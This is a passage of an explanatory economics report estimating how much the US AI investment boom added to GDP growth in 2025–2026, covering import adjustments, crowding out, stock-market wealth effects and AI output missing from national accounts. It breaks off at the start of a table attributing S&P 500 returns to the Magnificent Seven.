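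The gross contribution measures how much AI projects added to spending by US companies, while the import-adjusted contribution measures how much they added to US production. GDP measures production, so the import-adjusted figure is the right one for how much AI investment added to GDP growth.

Analysts who subtract imports from AI investment must decide which imports are for AI. The trade category for computers includes laptops that households buy, which count as consumption, not investment. Subtracting them from AI investment makes the result too low. The same goes for imported chips that end up in cars or washing machines.

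Because some imported computers are laptops for consumers, Soto and colleagues subtract only part of computer imports. The part they subtract equals the share of capital goods in combined imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imports $60 billion of capital goods for every $40 billion of consumer goods, they subtract 60% of computer imports. This is probably too little during an AI boom, since data centre servers make up a larger share of computer imports than capital goods do of the combined total. The method also leaves out imported cooling and electrical equipment. Their results are therefore likely to be somewhat high, while estimates that subtract every imported computer and chip are likely to be low.

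The estimate also depends on which categories of investment are counted. Information processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers, so Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, prefers to count only computers and software in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*. He accepts that some of this is ordinary office spending but assumes that AI accounts for most of the recent increase. That assumption is more plausible for computers than for software, because businesses were buying more software every year long before ChatGPT.

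Software matters a great deal once imports are out of the picture, because most of the equipment is foreign and the accounts treat most software as American. Carpinelli and colleagues break down the growth of investment by type, which allows a rough calculation of how much of their GDP contribution came from software:

| Points of GDP growth, 2025 | January–March | April–June | July–September | Average |
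|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| After subtracting technology imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Of which software | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After imports, without software | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The last row, which is close to Goldman's "basically zero", assumes that none of the extra software spending was due to AI and that all the imported technology was. Crediting all of the software to AI gives about 0.4 points. Neither extreme is likely to be right, because the software total includes AI firms' own software and the AI tools that businesses buy, but also payroll systems and accounting packages.

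Morningstar objects to the zero estimate for other reasons. The estimate leaves out data centre buildings and non-computer equipment such as generators and cooling units. It also leaves out spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment in intangible assets. For example, an AI lab that rents computing power to train a model may be doing R&D, which statisticians count as investment. Morningstar adds that the BEA misses part of the investment in IT equipment, and that AI's contribution would be 0.6 percentage points if that part were counted. Goldman's economists had themselves argued in September 2025 that official figures missed much AI activity (Fortune, 2025).

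Profits on chip design complicate the import adjustment further. Suppose a cloud company imports a $3 million rack assembled in Mexico, and $1.5 million of the price goes to Nvidia for designing the chips. The import figure includes the full $3 million, though an American company earned half of it. For GDP to be correct, statisticians also have to record $1.5 million of exports, because Nvidia's US staff in effect sold their design work to the foreign manufacturers.

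Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may not fully record this design income as exports of services, which would make measured GDP too low. Even if the accounts do record it, an analyst who subtracts computer imports from computer investment still leaves it out of AI's contribution, because it isn't part of trade in computers. If Nvidia books the profit in a foreign subsidiary, it isn't part of US GDP, although it still belongs to Nvidia's shareholders. An extra $30 billion of design income in a year would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth, so counting it could close part of the gap between the modest and large estimates, though probably not most of it.

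Carpinelli and colleagues also avoided the import problem by adding up what US technology industries produced instead of adding up spending. Computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. This is higher than their import-adjusted figures for investment, partly because it includes sales of AI services as well as the construction of data centres. But about half of the contribution came from computer systems design, an industry made up largely of IT consultants and programmers, many of whom work on projects unrelated to AI.

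Imports account for the largest part of the gap between the estimates. Subtracting them lowered the average contribution in Carpinelli and colleagues' data by 0.4 percentage points, the first-quarter contribution by 1.0 point, and MRB's figure for the year by 0.4–0.5 points. Software accounts for the next largest part, about 0.3 points. The remaining categories and the chip designers' profits seem to matter less.

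The companies' own spending offers a check on these results. US AI capital spending rose by $95–150 billion in 2025, using the low and high estimates for each year. That is 0.3–0.5% of GDP, about half the contribution that most analysts find before subtracting imports, which suggests that the broad categories of the national accounts include much growth that AI did not cause. If only 38% of the spending was on US production, as in the server example, AI investment added 0.1–0.2 points to growth. Allowing for design profits and some of the software, a reasonable range for 2025 is 0.1–0.4 points, out of growth of 2.1%.

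### The contribution in 2026

Soto and colleagues add up software, computers, data centre construction and power facilities, then subtract part of computer imports. Axios gives their figures for two quarters, with one further step of addition here for the investment in early 2026:

| Percentage points | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
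| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Import-adjusted contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GDP growth, as then published | 0.5% | 2.1% |

After subtracting imports, AI-related investment made up about 35% of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annualised 39.9% that quarter, a little faster than the 36.1% for equipment and software together a year earlier. These shares of growth can change sharply when GDP growth is revised. In the fourth quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed 0.14 percentage points, which was 28% of growth when the BEA estimated that GDP had grown by 0.5%, but is 70% now that the agency puts growth at 0.2%.

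Any recent quarterly estimate is uncertain because import data can change a lot between releases. In its second estimate for the first quarter of 2026, the BEA calculated that all imports together had subtracted 2.59 points from growth. A month later it cut that to 1.49 points (Wiseman 2026, *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March*). The 1.1-point revision was larger than the whole import-adjusted contribution of AI, though not all of it concerned computers.

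Knightley compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out these jumps. He calculates the share of growth in three ways from the same official data:

| What he counts | Share of growth, second quarter of 2026 | Average of the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All information processing equipment, software and data centre construction | 50% | 47% |
| Computers and software only | 44% | 43% |
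| Computers, software and data centres, minus net imports of computers and chips | 36% | 37% |

GDP grew by a little over 2%, so the three shares come to roughly 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8 percentage points. Knightley considers the last share the fairest, and rounds it down to about a third because some of the spending is not on AI.

Subtracting imports matters less in Knightley's calculation than in the others, perhaps because of how he adjusts for prices. Monthly US imports of technology goods tripled in two years to $60 billion, but chip prices also surged. He removes the price increases with an index of what US producers charge for electronic components. If the value of imports rises 30% and prices rise 20%, the volume rises only 8%. This is right in principle, because real GDP growth measures changes in volume. But the investment figures use different price indexes. If those indexes rise less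 for the same servers, investment volumes grow faster than import volumes, and his estimate of the contribution to GDP growth is too high.

The economist Menzie Chinn subtracts imports of semiconductors as well as computers, and finds a much smaller contribution to growth. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), which uses data up to the second quarter of 2026, he judged AI investment and AI imports to be "a wash" except in that last quarter. His result for the first quarter of 2026 is therefore close to zero, compared with 0.73 points from Soto and colleagues. Chinn's figure is lower partly because he doesn't reduce the imports for goods that go to consumers, and because he leaves out data centre buildings and power stations, which are mostly domestic.

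The BEA first estimated US GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised the estimate to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown attributes the increase partly to stronger business investment, driven by the AI buildout and software. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annualised 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%.

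In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn found that the revision had raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, and that the two roughly offset each other. On his definitions, AI therefore added almost nothing to the fastest growth in three years. After the first estimate, James Hamilton had described a big contribution from AI investment and a "more modest" one after subtracting imports, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

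Analysts at the Russian firm Euler estimate that imported AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from GDP growth in that quarter (Kommersant, 2026). If Chinn's two sides, investment and imports, are equal and Euler's estimate is right, AI investment added about 1.5 points before subtracting imports, or a third of growth. Euler attributes part of the import surge to a tariff that was due on 4 December on products made from polysilicon, the raw material for chips. Some of that equipment may have gone into stock and would be counted as investment only later. As in early 2025, this would make the third-quarter contribution look too small.

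The evidence points to a larger contribution from AI investment to GDP growth in 2026 than in 2025, but less clearly than the investment figures alone do. In March, Goldman Sachs expected AI spending to add about 1.5 percentage points to the growth of capital spending in 2026 but only 0.1–0.2 points to GDP growth, according to Fortune (2026). Soto and colleagues' first-quarter result is well above that GDP forecast, and Chinn's third-quarter result is slightly below it.

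### The other side of the ledger: Taiwan and South Korea

The equipment that the US imports counts towards the GDP of the countries that make it. Hatzius said that much US AI investment "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to Korean GDP". Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. AI chips in data centres need large amounts of a fast version of DRAM.

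US trade statistics partly obscure where the value of imported servers is created. In the first three quarters of 2025, US server imports were worth almost twice as much as a year earlier, and they came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Customs records assign a server to the country it comes from, so a server assembled in Mexico with Taiwanese chips and Korean memory counts as a Mexican import. Mexico's GDP includes only the value that its own factories add. The value of the chips and memory counts towards the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea, except for the share that American designers earn.

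The same order also matters far more to a small economy than to a large one. If American data centre owners bought $30 billion more chips in a year, and the whole amount were value added in Taiwan, US investment and imports would both rise by about 0.1% of GDP and cancel out in US GDP. Taiwan's economy is about a thirtieth the size of the American one, so the order would add around 3% to its GDP. In South Korea, whose economy is about twice as large as Taiwan's, the same value added would raise GDP by about 1.5%.

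Growth in these countries is still a poor measure of how much AI investment is spent abroad. Their chip makers also sell to phone makers, carmakers and data centres outside the United States, and the countries' growth depends on domestic spending too. The countries also import some of what they need, including chipmaking machines from the United States and the Netherlands.

Some of the money returns as payments for American services, as when foreign companies rent computing capacity in US data centres. US exports of computer services reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about $8 billion (11%) more than a year earlier. That increase was less than 0.03% of US GDP, far too little to offset the growth in imported servers in 2025.

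## What growth would have been without the AI boom

Subtracting AI investment from GDP growth understates the growth the US would have had without it, because some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses. Jason Furman, who calculated the 92% share for the first half of 2025, thought this shift might have replaced about half of what AI added. In a post that Lichtenberg quotes, he reasoned that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom.

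On that basis, growth in the half-year would have been about 0.9% without the boom, against an actual 1.6%. Carpinelli and colleagues subtract technology imports, which reduces the boom's average contribution over the two quarters to only about 0.45 points. Growth without the boom would then have been at least 1.1%, even if no other sector had grown faster.

Furman's "half" was a rough guess, which he replaced a year later with a simulation. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, to compare the actual economy with one without a data centre boom. He found that the buildout alone raised GDP by about 0.3%, and that the buildout and the stock market boom together raised it by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

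These percentages are the boom's total effect on the level of GDP up to late 2026. Spread over three years, 0.6% comes to 0.2 points of growth a year. The effect is small partly because most of the equipment is imported. The model also assumes that the Fed reacts. The economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above its target, so the extra demand led to higher interest rates, which held back housing. If the Fed had ignored the extra demand, GDP and inflation would both have risen more.

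Furman stresses that this is only one model. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are small and debatable.

### Crowding out through interest rates

Crowding out is the loss of other investment when one kind of spending raises interest rates or takes scarce resources. Economists usually apply the term to government deficits. Krugman (2026) explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* that crowding out depends on the economy being near full employment. When most workers and savings are already in use, a new borrower has to bid them away from other users. Extra spending can instead encourage other investment when many people are out of work, because businesses are more willing to expand when they have more customers.

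Krugman thinks the AI boom is now crowding out almost everything else. He argues that the boom is the main cause of the rise in long-term interest rates, and that AI companies themselves hardly react to higher rates because their chips lose value so quickly. Suppose a company borrows $100 million and repays it in equal yearly amounts over the life of the asset:

| Asset | Yearly payment at 5% | Yearly payment at 6% | Increase |
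|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that last 5 years | $23.1 million | $23.7 million | 3% |
| A building that lasts 30 years | $6.5 million | $7.3 million | 12% |

A one-point rise in rates therefore discourages builders of homes and offices about four times as much as buyers of chips.

Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle found a much smaller crowding-out effect in August 2026, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. They estimated AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or 2% of GDP. Debt issued by AI companies had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, which had perhaps reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion, or 0.03% of GDP. They concluded that commentators exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and the activity it displaces.

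The $10 billion covers only the effect of AI companies' borrowing on other companies' borrowing costs. Krugman is talking about the general level of interest rates, which also affects mortgages and government debt. That level has risen a great deal, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries) passed 5.30% around the start of October 2026, a level rarely seen since 2002, according to *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026).

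How much of the rise in Treasury yields is due to AI is disputed. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, reports the argument that hyperscalers' bonds draw money away from Treasuries, so the government has to offer higher yields. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, writes that the usual view blames AI for most of the roughly one-point rise in the ten-year yield over the past year. He is not sure he agrees, because investors may instead expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher. The two explanations overlap if the Fed keeps rates high partly because of demand from the AI boom.

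Goldman's figures imply that each 0.05-point rise in borrowing costs reduces investment by $10 billion. If AI had caused half of the one-point rise in Treasury yields, and companies' borrowing costs had risen by the same amount, investment would have fallen by about $100 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. That is as large as the whole gain from the buildout in Furman's simulation. The extrapolation is crude, since investment may not fall in proportion and takes time to respond, but it shows that AI's net effect on growth depends heavily on how much of the rise in rates it caused.

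The effect was probably small in 2024 and 2025, when AI companies mostly paid for their investment out of their own cash flow. Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, found no sign in national data that companies as a whole needed much outside money to invest (*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, briefing notes, early 2026). By September, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projected that capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time. Their borrowing therefore matters much more for growth in 2026 than for the 2024–2025 rise in share prices.

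### Crowding out of workers, chips and electricity

Baker thinks that interest rates are now the less important part of crowding out, and that AI companies are taking workers and materials directly from other investors. He gives these figures, most of them from the first GDP estimate for the third quarter of 2026:

- Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and businesses in several regions report that they can't find construction workers.
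- Housing construction shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter and has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.
- Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, after falling for decades before the boom.
- Real spending on other types of equipment has barely risen in two years.

Goldman's economists say one reason contractors move workers and machinery to data centres is that gross margins on building them are more than twice those on non-tech projects. Axios gives no figure for how much other construction is lost as a result.

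Krugman finds that, as a share of GDP, business investment in information processing equipment and software has risen since the start of 2023 while all other investment has fallen. In the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, which he attributes mostly to large inflows of money from abroad. He sees no such inflow now.

Investment outside AI was also weak in individual quarters. Fixed investment outside the AI categories fell at an annual rate of 10% in the last quarter of 2025 and took a percentage point off GDP growth, according to Levine's *AI Investment Shines in a Sluggish Economy*. An analyst at the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics called the decline in non-AI equipment investment "worryingly broad-based", as cited in Edwards (2026), *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*.

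These figures show that other investment fell while AI investment rose, but AI may not have caused the fall. Bivens lists other reasons for companies to hold back: uncertainty over tariffs, deportations, doubts about the Fed's independence, and upward pressure on interest rates from the 2025 tax law. Baker also mentions deportations as a reason for the shortage of builders. Krugman's comparison starts in 2023, soon after the Fed had raised interest rates sharply, and higher rates would have hurt investment in housing and offices with or without AI.

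Construction prices help to show whether data centres were outbidding other projects for workers and materials, which should raise prices, or other investors were withdrawing for their own reasons, which should leave prices flat. Wolf Street's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings* reports that prices for nonresidential construction were flat from the beginning of 2023 to the middle of 2025. They then began to rise, and in January 2026 were 2.8% higher than a year earlier, with almost all of the increase in the last four months. Trucking Dive reports that the cost of construction inputs rose at an annual rate of 12.6% in the first two months of 2026.

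Non-data-centre building was already shrinking in the first half of 2025, before costs rose sharply. This suggests that weak demand explains the early decline and that competition from data centres became important only later. Even then, tariffs on building materials may account for some of the increase in costs.

Data centre construction was also too small in 2025 to displace much other building. It grew by roughly $10 billion, while all US construction totalled around $2 trillion. Even if every extra dollar had replaced a dollar of other building, the loss would have been 0.03% of GDP. The effect can still be large in places where several projects compete for the same electricians.

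Data centres also compete for chips and electricity. Krugman notes that their demand for memory chips has raised costs for carmakers and PC makers. Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research made a similar argument about electricity in August 2025. He said utility bills were rising substantially in parts of the Midwest and Southeast, which left households with less to spend on other things (Ma 2025, *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*). Neither estimates the effect on GDP.

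AI also displaces other technology spending. For example, a company with a large bill for AI tokens may cancel other software. Rindels and Mericle think this has little effect on GDP, because it mostly moves spending from one product to another. But it means that an estimate of AI investment alone overstates the total increase in investment.

Imports limit both AI's contribution to growth and crowding out, because the work is done abroad. A server built in Taiwan takes no American factory worker away from another job. Foreigners also finance part of these imports, because a country that imports more than it exports must borrow from abroad or sell assets to cover the difference. Baker puts the real trade deficit in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $1.32 trillion, close to the record set in early 2025. By then, foreigners may have been financing more of the boom than Krugman allows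 for.

### The wealth effect: from share prices to GDP

Households whose shares have risen in value tend to spend more. Economists estimate this wealth effect by multiplying two numbers:

extra consumer spending = change in households' share wealth × share of each extra dollar that they spend

Each extra dollar of share wealth adds little to household spending. Bivens uses the standard estimate of about two cents. By that estimate, a household whose shares gain $50,000 spends about $1,000 more a year. Bivens says that housing wealth has at least twice the effect.

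Pantheon applied the method to the Magnificent Seven (Edwards, 2026, *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks*). It estimated that households' holdings of these companies gained $3.8 trillion in 2025, which raised consumer spending in the last quarter by 0.4% and added 0.3 points to GDP growth over the year. US consumers spend about $21 trillion a year, so 0.4% is about $85 billion, or just over two cents for each dollar gained.

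Pantheon's wealth figure looks high. The seven companies together gained only about $4 trillion in market value in 2025, and foreign investors own part of their shares. If households received three-quarters of the gain, or $3 trillion, the contribution would be a little over 0.2 points. Apple and Tesla are also among the seven, and AI was not the only reason for their gains.

Bivens calculates the effect of a fall in share prices instead. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, which trade at a price-earnings ratio (share price divided by yearly earnings per share) of about 40. If the ratio fell to 30 and earnings stayed the same, the shares would lose a quarter of their value, making households $10 trillion poorer. Households would then spend $200 billion less, or about 0.65% of GDP.

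Bivens uses this 0.65% as an aggressive estimate of how much the wealth effect has been adding to growth, but it is better read as the amount at risk if share prices fall. In his slides, *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, he says the real number might be lower because prices could take more than a year to fall and because AI-related shares account for only 50–60% of the market's growth since 2022. Counting only the AI-related part gives 0.3–0.4% of GDP.

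| Case | Change in share wealth | Extra spending, at about 2 cents per dollar | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon: Magnificent Seven gains in 2025 | +$3.8 trillion | +$85 billion | +0.3% |
| The same, if households received three-quarters | +$3 trillion | +$65 billion | +0.2% |
| Bivens: all shares fall by a quarter | −$10 trillion | −$200 billion | −0.65% |
| AI-related part of that fall | −$5–6 trillion | −$100–120 billion | −0.3–0.4% |

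The economists Bigot and Espic, cited by Menzie Chinn, give a higher estimate. They attribute about half of 2025's 2% growth in consumer spending to share wealth, according to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026). That half is about $210 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. If households spend two cents of each extra dollar of share wealth, this would take a gain of more than $10 trillion, but the whole S&P 500 gained $8.6 trillion in 2025 and households don't own all of it. The estimate can be right only if households spend more than two cents per dollar or were still spending gains from earlier years. It also covers all shares, not only AI-related ones.

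The weakest part of all these estimates is the share of each dollar gained that households are assumed to spend. Richer households own most shares and tend to spend less of any gain. People may also wait to see whether a gain lasts, especially when prices move as fast as they have recently. Household share holdings rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Peck and Phillips. The formula gives $214 billion of extra spending from that rise, but the S&P 500 was only about 8% up on the year by the start of December. Much of the quarter's gain must have made up for earlier losses or disappeared later. In the same data, holdings fell by $7.78 trillion in the second quarter of 2022, but consumer spending still grew that year.

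Baker finds the wealth effect plausible because wages can't explain recent spending. Consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while total wages had risen only 0.6% over the previous year after inflation. He infers that richer households are probably spending their stock gains, though he adds that some people are drawing on savings. Ruling out wages is weaker evidence than measuring what shareholders spend.

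A reasonable estimate is that the AI-related wealth effect added 0.2–0.4 points to growth in 2025, about the same as the 0.1–0.4 points that AI investment added directly after subtracting imports. Pantheon's estimates are similar. It attributes nearly a fifth of the 2.2% growth over the year to the fourth quarter, or about 0.4 points, to AI capital spending, and 0.3 points to the wealth effect. Bivens considers the wealth effect larger than the investment effect, which he puts at 0.35 points before subtracting imports. That is how much more AI-related categories contributed to growth in the first half of 2025 than in an average year from 2007 to 2019. A later summary, the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, puts the two effects together at over a percentage point. That is probably too high for 2025, because it combines an investment figure that doesn't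 subtract imports with a generous estimate of the wealth effect.

Rising share prices can raise GDP through the wealth effect, whereas the usual assumption is that AI spending raises GDP and profits, which then raise share prices. If investors come to expect large profits from AI, share prices rise and households spend more on restaurants and holidays, even if no company has yet built a data centre. GDP and AI shares can therefore rise together without data centre construction having caused much of either, so a strong economy is weak evidence that capital spending explains the share gains.

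Dutta argued that investors were encouraging more AI spending by rewarding companies that announced it, and that the rising market also gave the Fed a reason to keep interest rates high. High rates hold back housing and other investment, which offsets part of the wealth effect. Furman's simulation includes the Fed's reaction, and the stock market still accounts for at least half of the 0.6% gain in GDP.

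The wealth effect also works in reverse. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, an Atlanta Fed study, Mitra and Rapach (2026) project substantial declines in consumption if the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%. If household stock holdings fell in line with the index, Bivens's figures of $40 trillion in holdings and two cents of spending per dollar of wealth would imply spending cuts of $200 billion, $280 billion and $400 billion, or about 0.65%, 0.9% and 1.3% of GDP.

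### Output that GDP may miss

The estimates so far concern measured GDP. AI may also produce output that the national accounts record late, record in the wrong place or miss entirely. If so, the boom has done more for the economy than the official figures show. But output missing from the accounts cannot explain any of the 2.1% growth that the BEA reported for 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey try to measure the AI economy as if it were a separate country, which they call "AI GDP". This country imports electricity, labour and chips from the human economy, and sells AI services back to it. They estimate its size in three steps:

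1. They estimate how much computing American AI data centres do, from the electricity they use and the types of chips they own, and value it at the price of renting those chips. This gives $90 billion for 2024 and $219 billion for 2025.
2. They assume that half of the computing trains new models, which counts as investment, and half runs models for customers, which they value at 1.5 times its computing cost. After subtracting power and labour, AI GDP comes to about $250 billion in 2025, up from $102 billion in 2024.
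3. They adjust for quality. The price of running a model of a given ability falls by about 94% a year, so the same money buys roughly 16 times as much. With this adjustment, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in each year.

The $250 billion can't simply be added to official GDP, which already includes ChatGPT subscriptions and some of the spending on training. The quality adjustment could have a larger effect. If the quality improvements passed fully into the final goods and services that people buy, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound, and don't claim that official growth figures are now very inaccurate.

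The upper bound assumes that better scores on AI tests are worth proportionally more to users. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI that answers customers' emails. A year later, the same money buys a much more capable model, and the index counts 16 times as much output. The true gain is tiny if customers get slightly clearer answers to the same questions, but it may be large if the company uses the new capacity to do work it previously couldn't afford. The even split between training and use is also an assumption, because companies don't publish the actual split.

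In September 2025, Goldman's economists made a more conservative estimate of the AI output missing from official GDP. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*, reports that they took US companies' revenue from AI infrastructure and subtracted price increases, sales abroad of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs. They estimated that AI had added $160 billion to GDP since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Official statistics recorded only $45 billion, or 0.1 points a year, which leaves about 0.2 points a year uncounted.

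Goldman's explanation is that the accounts treat chips as parts, not as investment, so a chip counts only when somebody buys a final product that contains it, such as a laptop. The estimate is wrong to the extent that statisticians do record AI servers as investment, since a server's price includes its chips. It also depends on how accurately the economists separated American from foreign production in the companies' revenues, which is difficult with a chip designer such as Nvidia.

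Once running, AI data centres also produce services that can add to measured GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, which costs $4.5 million to bring into service, earns that back in around one year. In October 2025, cloud companies listed such racks for rent at $6.6–10.1 million a year, while electricity, maintenance and other running costs were only about $0.2 million. At those prices a rack would earn back its cost in five to eight months, but the researchers chose a longer estimate to allow for costs they could not measure.

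The result assumes that customers rent every rack all the time and pay the list price. Large customers usually sign long contracts at a discount, so Korinek and McKelvey value computing at the lowest contract rates they could find. The table repeats the calculation with less favourable assumptions. The discounts and the 80% figure are illustrative.

| Price and use | Rent a year | Payback period |
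|---|---|---|
| Lowest list price ($10.50 per chip per hour), always rented | $6.6 million | 8 months |
| Half the lowest list price, rented 80% of the time | $2.6 million | 1.8 years |
| $3 per chip per hour, rented 80% of the time | $1.5 million | 3.4 years |

None of these cases includes the cost of staff, cloud software or finance. A 3.4-year payback could still be profitable, but only if the chips keep earning for several more years. Van Nieuwerburgh lists obsolescence and uncertain resale values among the main risks to investors in data centres. An eight-month payback would not last, because a yearly return of well over 100% would attract new data centres until rents fell. The short payback probably reflects the shortage of computing capacity in late 2025.

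Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that yearly revenue from new data centres could soon be of the same order as the investment in them, and could add as much to GDP. The GDP effect also depends on most of the computing going to final users, such as consumers, governments, foreign customers and researchers. If a bank buys AI to process its paperwork, the payment is an intermediate cost, and GDP rises only if the bank produces more.

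Cloud revenue gives a rough check on how much AI services added to growth. The three largest cloud companies had revenue of about $350 billion over four quarters, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, and it was growing at well over 20% a year. Growth of 20% would add about $60 billion a year, or 0.2% of US GDP. But the total includes ordinary cloud services, sales outside the United States and sales to other businesses, and it leaves out the computing that companies such as Google use themselves. AI services probably added less than 0.2 points to measured growth in 2025.

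AI could also raise GDP by making workers in other industries more productive. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has followed similar trends in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Pantheon, which groups industries by how much they use AI, finds faster productivity growth where use is highest and a slowdown elsewhere. Neither finds a clear gain for the whole economy. This is not surprising so early, since productivity gains from earlier general technologies often came years after the investment.

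### Growth without the boom, by channel

Together, the investment and wealth effects added an estimated 0.3–0.8 percentage points to growth in 2025, before crowding out. Furman's simulation suggests that the lower half of this range is more likely, because its total for the whole boom up to late 2026 is only 0.6% of GDP. A reasonable range is 0.2–0.6 points, so without the AI boom the US economy would probably have grown by 1.5–1.9% in 2025 instead of 2.1%.

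| Channel | Effect on GDP | Rough size in 2025, in points of growth | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment, after imports | Raises it | 0.1–0.4 | Medium: depends on which categories and imports to count |
| Wealth effect of AI shares | Raises it | 0.2–0.4 | Medium to low: depends on how much of each dollar households spend |
| Sales of AI services to final users | Raises it | Under 0.2 | Low: companies don't report AI revenue separately |
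| Higher productivity in other industries | Raises it | Close to zero so far | Low: hard to separate from other trends |
| Higher interest rates | Lowers it | Under 0.1, probably more in 2026 | Low: economists disagree about why rates rose |
| Competition for building workers and materials | Lowers it | Under 0.1, probably more in 2026 | Medium for 2025, low for 2026 |
| Dearer chips and electricity | Lowers it | Unknown | Low: no estimate of the total |
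| Output missing from the accounts | None on measured GDP; raises true GDP | 0.2 (Goldman) to at most 4 (Korinek and McKelvey) | Very low: depends on what better AI is worth to users |

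## How much of the index gain came from AI-linked companies

The Magnificent Seven accounted for about 48% of the S&P 500's total return in 2024 and 2025. Longer lists of AI-linked companies account for roughly 60–70%, though part of that share is due to analysts choosing the companies after the rise. These percentages measure how much of the return came from the companies' stocks, not how much of it AI caused. Published figures range from 42% to 78% because analysts choose different companies, dates and methods.

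### The formula on a three-company index

Suppose an index consists of a chip maker worth $10 billion, a cloud company worth $30 billion and a soap maker worth $60 billion. Each company's contribution to the index's return is its starting weight times its own return.

| | Weight, year 1 | Return | Contribution | Weight, year 2 | Return | Contribution | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
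| Chip maker | 10% | 150% | 15 | 19.2% | 52% | 10 | 28 |
| Cloud company | 30% | 30% | 9 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 12.9 |
| Soap maker | 60% | 10% | 6 | 50.8% | 13.8% | 7 | 15.1 |
| Index | 100% | | 30 | 100% | | 20 | 56 |

The chip maker's 15 and 10 points add up to 25, but its two-year contribution is 28. By the second year the index has grown from 100 to 130, so 10% of it is worth 13% of the original amount:

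two-year contribution = year 1 contribution + (1 + index return in year 1) × year 2 contribution

Analysts also often say what an index would have returned "without" its AI companies, which can mean two things. Subtracting the chip maker's and the cloud company's contributions from the first year's 30% leaves 6%, but this treats the money in those two companies as if it had earned nothing. Leaving the two companies out of the index gives the soap maker's return, 10%. Both figures are correct, but 6% makes the rest of the market look weaker than it was.

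### Nvidia in 2024 and 2025

Nvidia was worth about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023, or 3.05% of the index. Its shares rose 171% in 2024, so it contributed 3.05% × 171% = 5.2 percentage points, about a fifth of the index's 25% return. RBC Wealth Management's *U.S. equity returns in 2024* puts Nvidia's contribution at 22% of the return, or 5.5 points. The difference is probably because data providers recalculate weights every day.

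Using the wrong weight causes much larger errors. First Trust's *The S&P 500 Index in 2024* gives Nvidia a 2024 weight of 5.7%, which looks like an average over the year. Multiplying that by Nvidia's 171% gain gives 9.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because much of the average weight came from the gain itself.

Nvidia made up about 6.6% of the index at the start of 2025 and returned 38.9% that year, which contributed 2.6 percentage points to the index's return. First Trust's *The S&P 500 Index 2025 Recap* (2026) gives 2.7. Nvidia's return was less than a quarter of its 2024 return, but its contribution was about half as large as in 2024 because its weight in the index had more than doubled. Over the two years, Nvidia contributed 5.2 + 1.25 × 2.7 = 8.6 points, or 18% of the index's total return.

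### The Magnificent Seven, company by company

The table shows the same calculation for all seven companies. The 2025 figures come from First Trust. Each 2024 figure is the company's approximate weight at the end of 2023 multiplied by its return, and rounding affects some totals.

| Percentage points | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | Share of two-year return |
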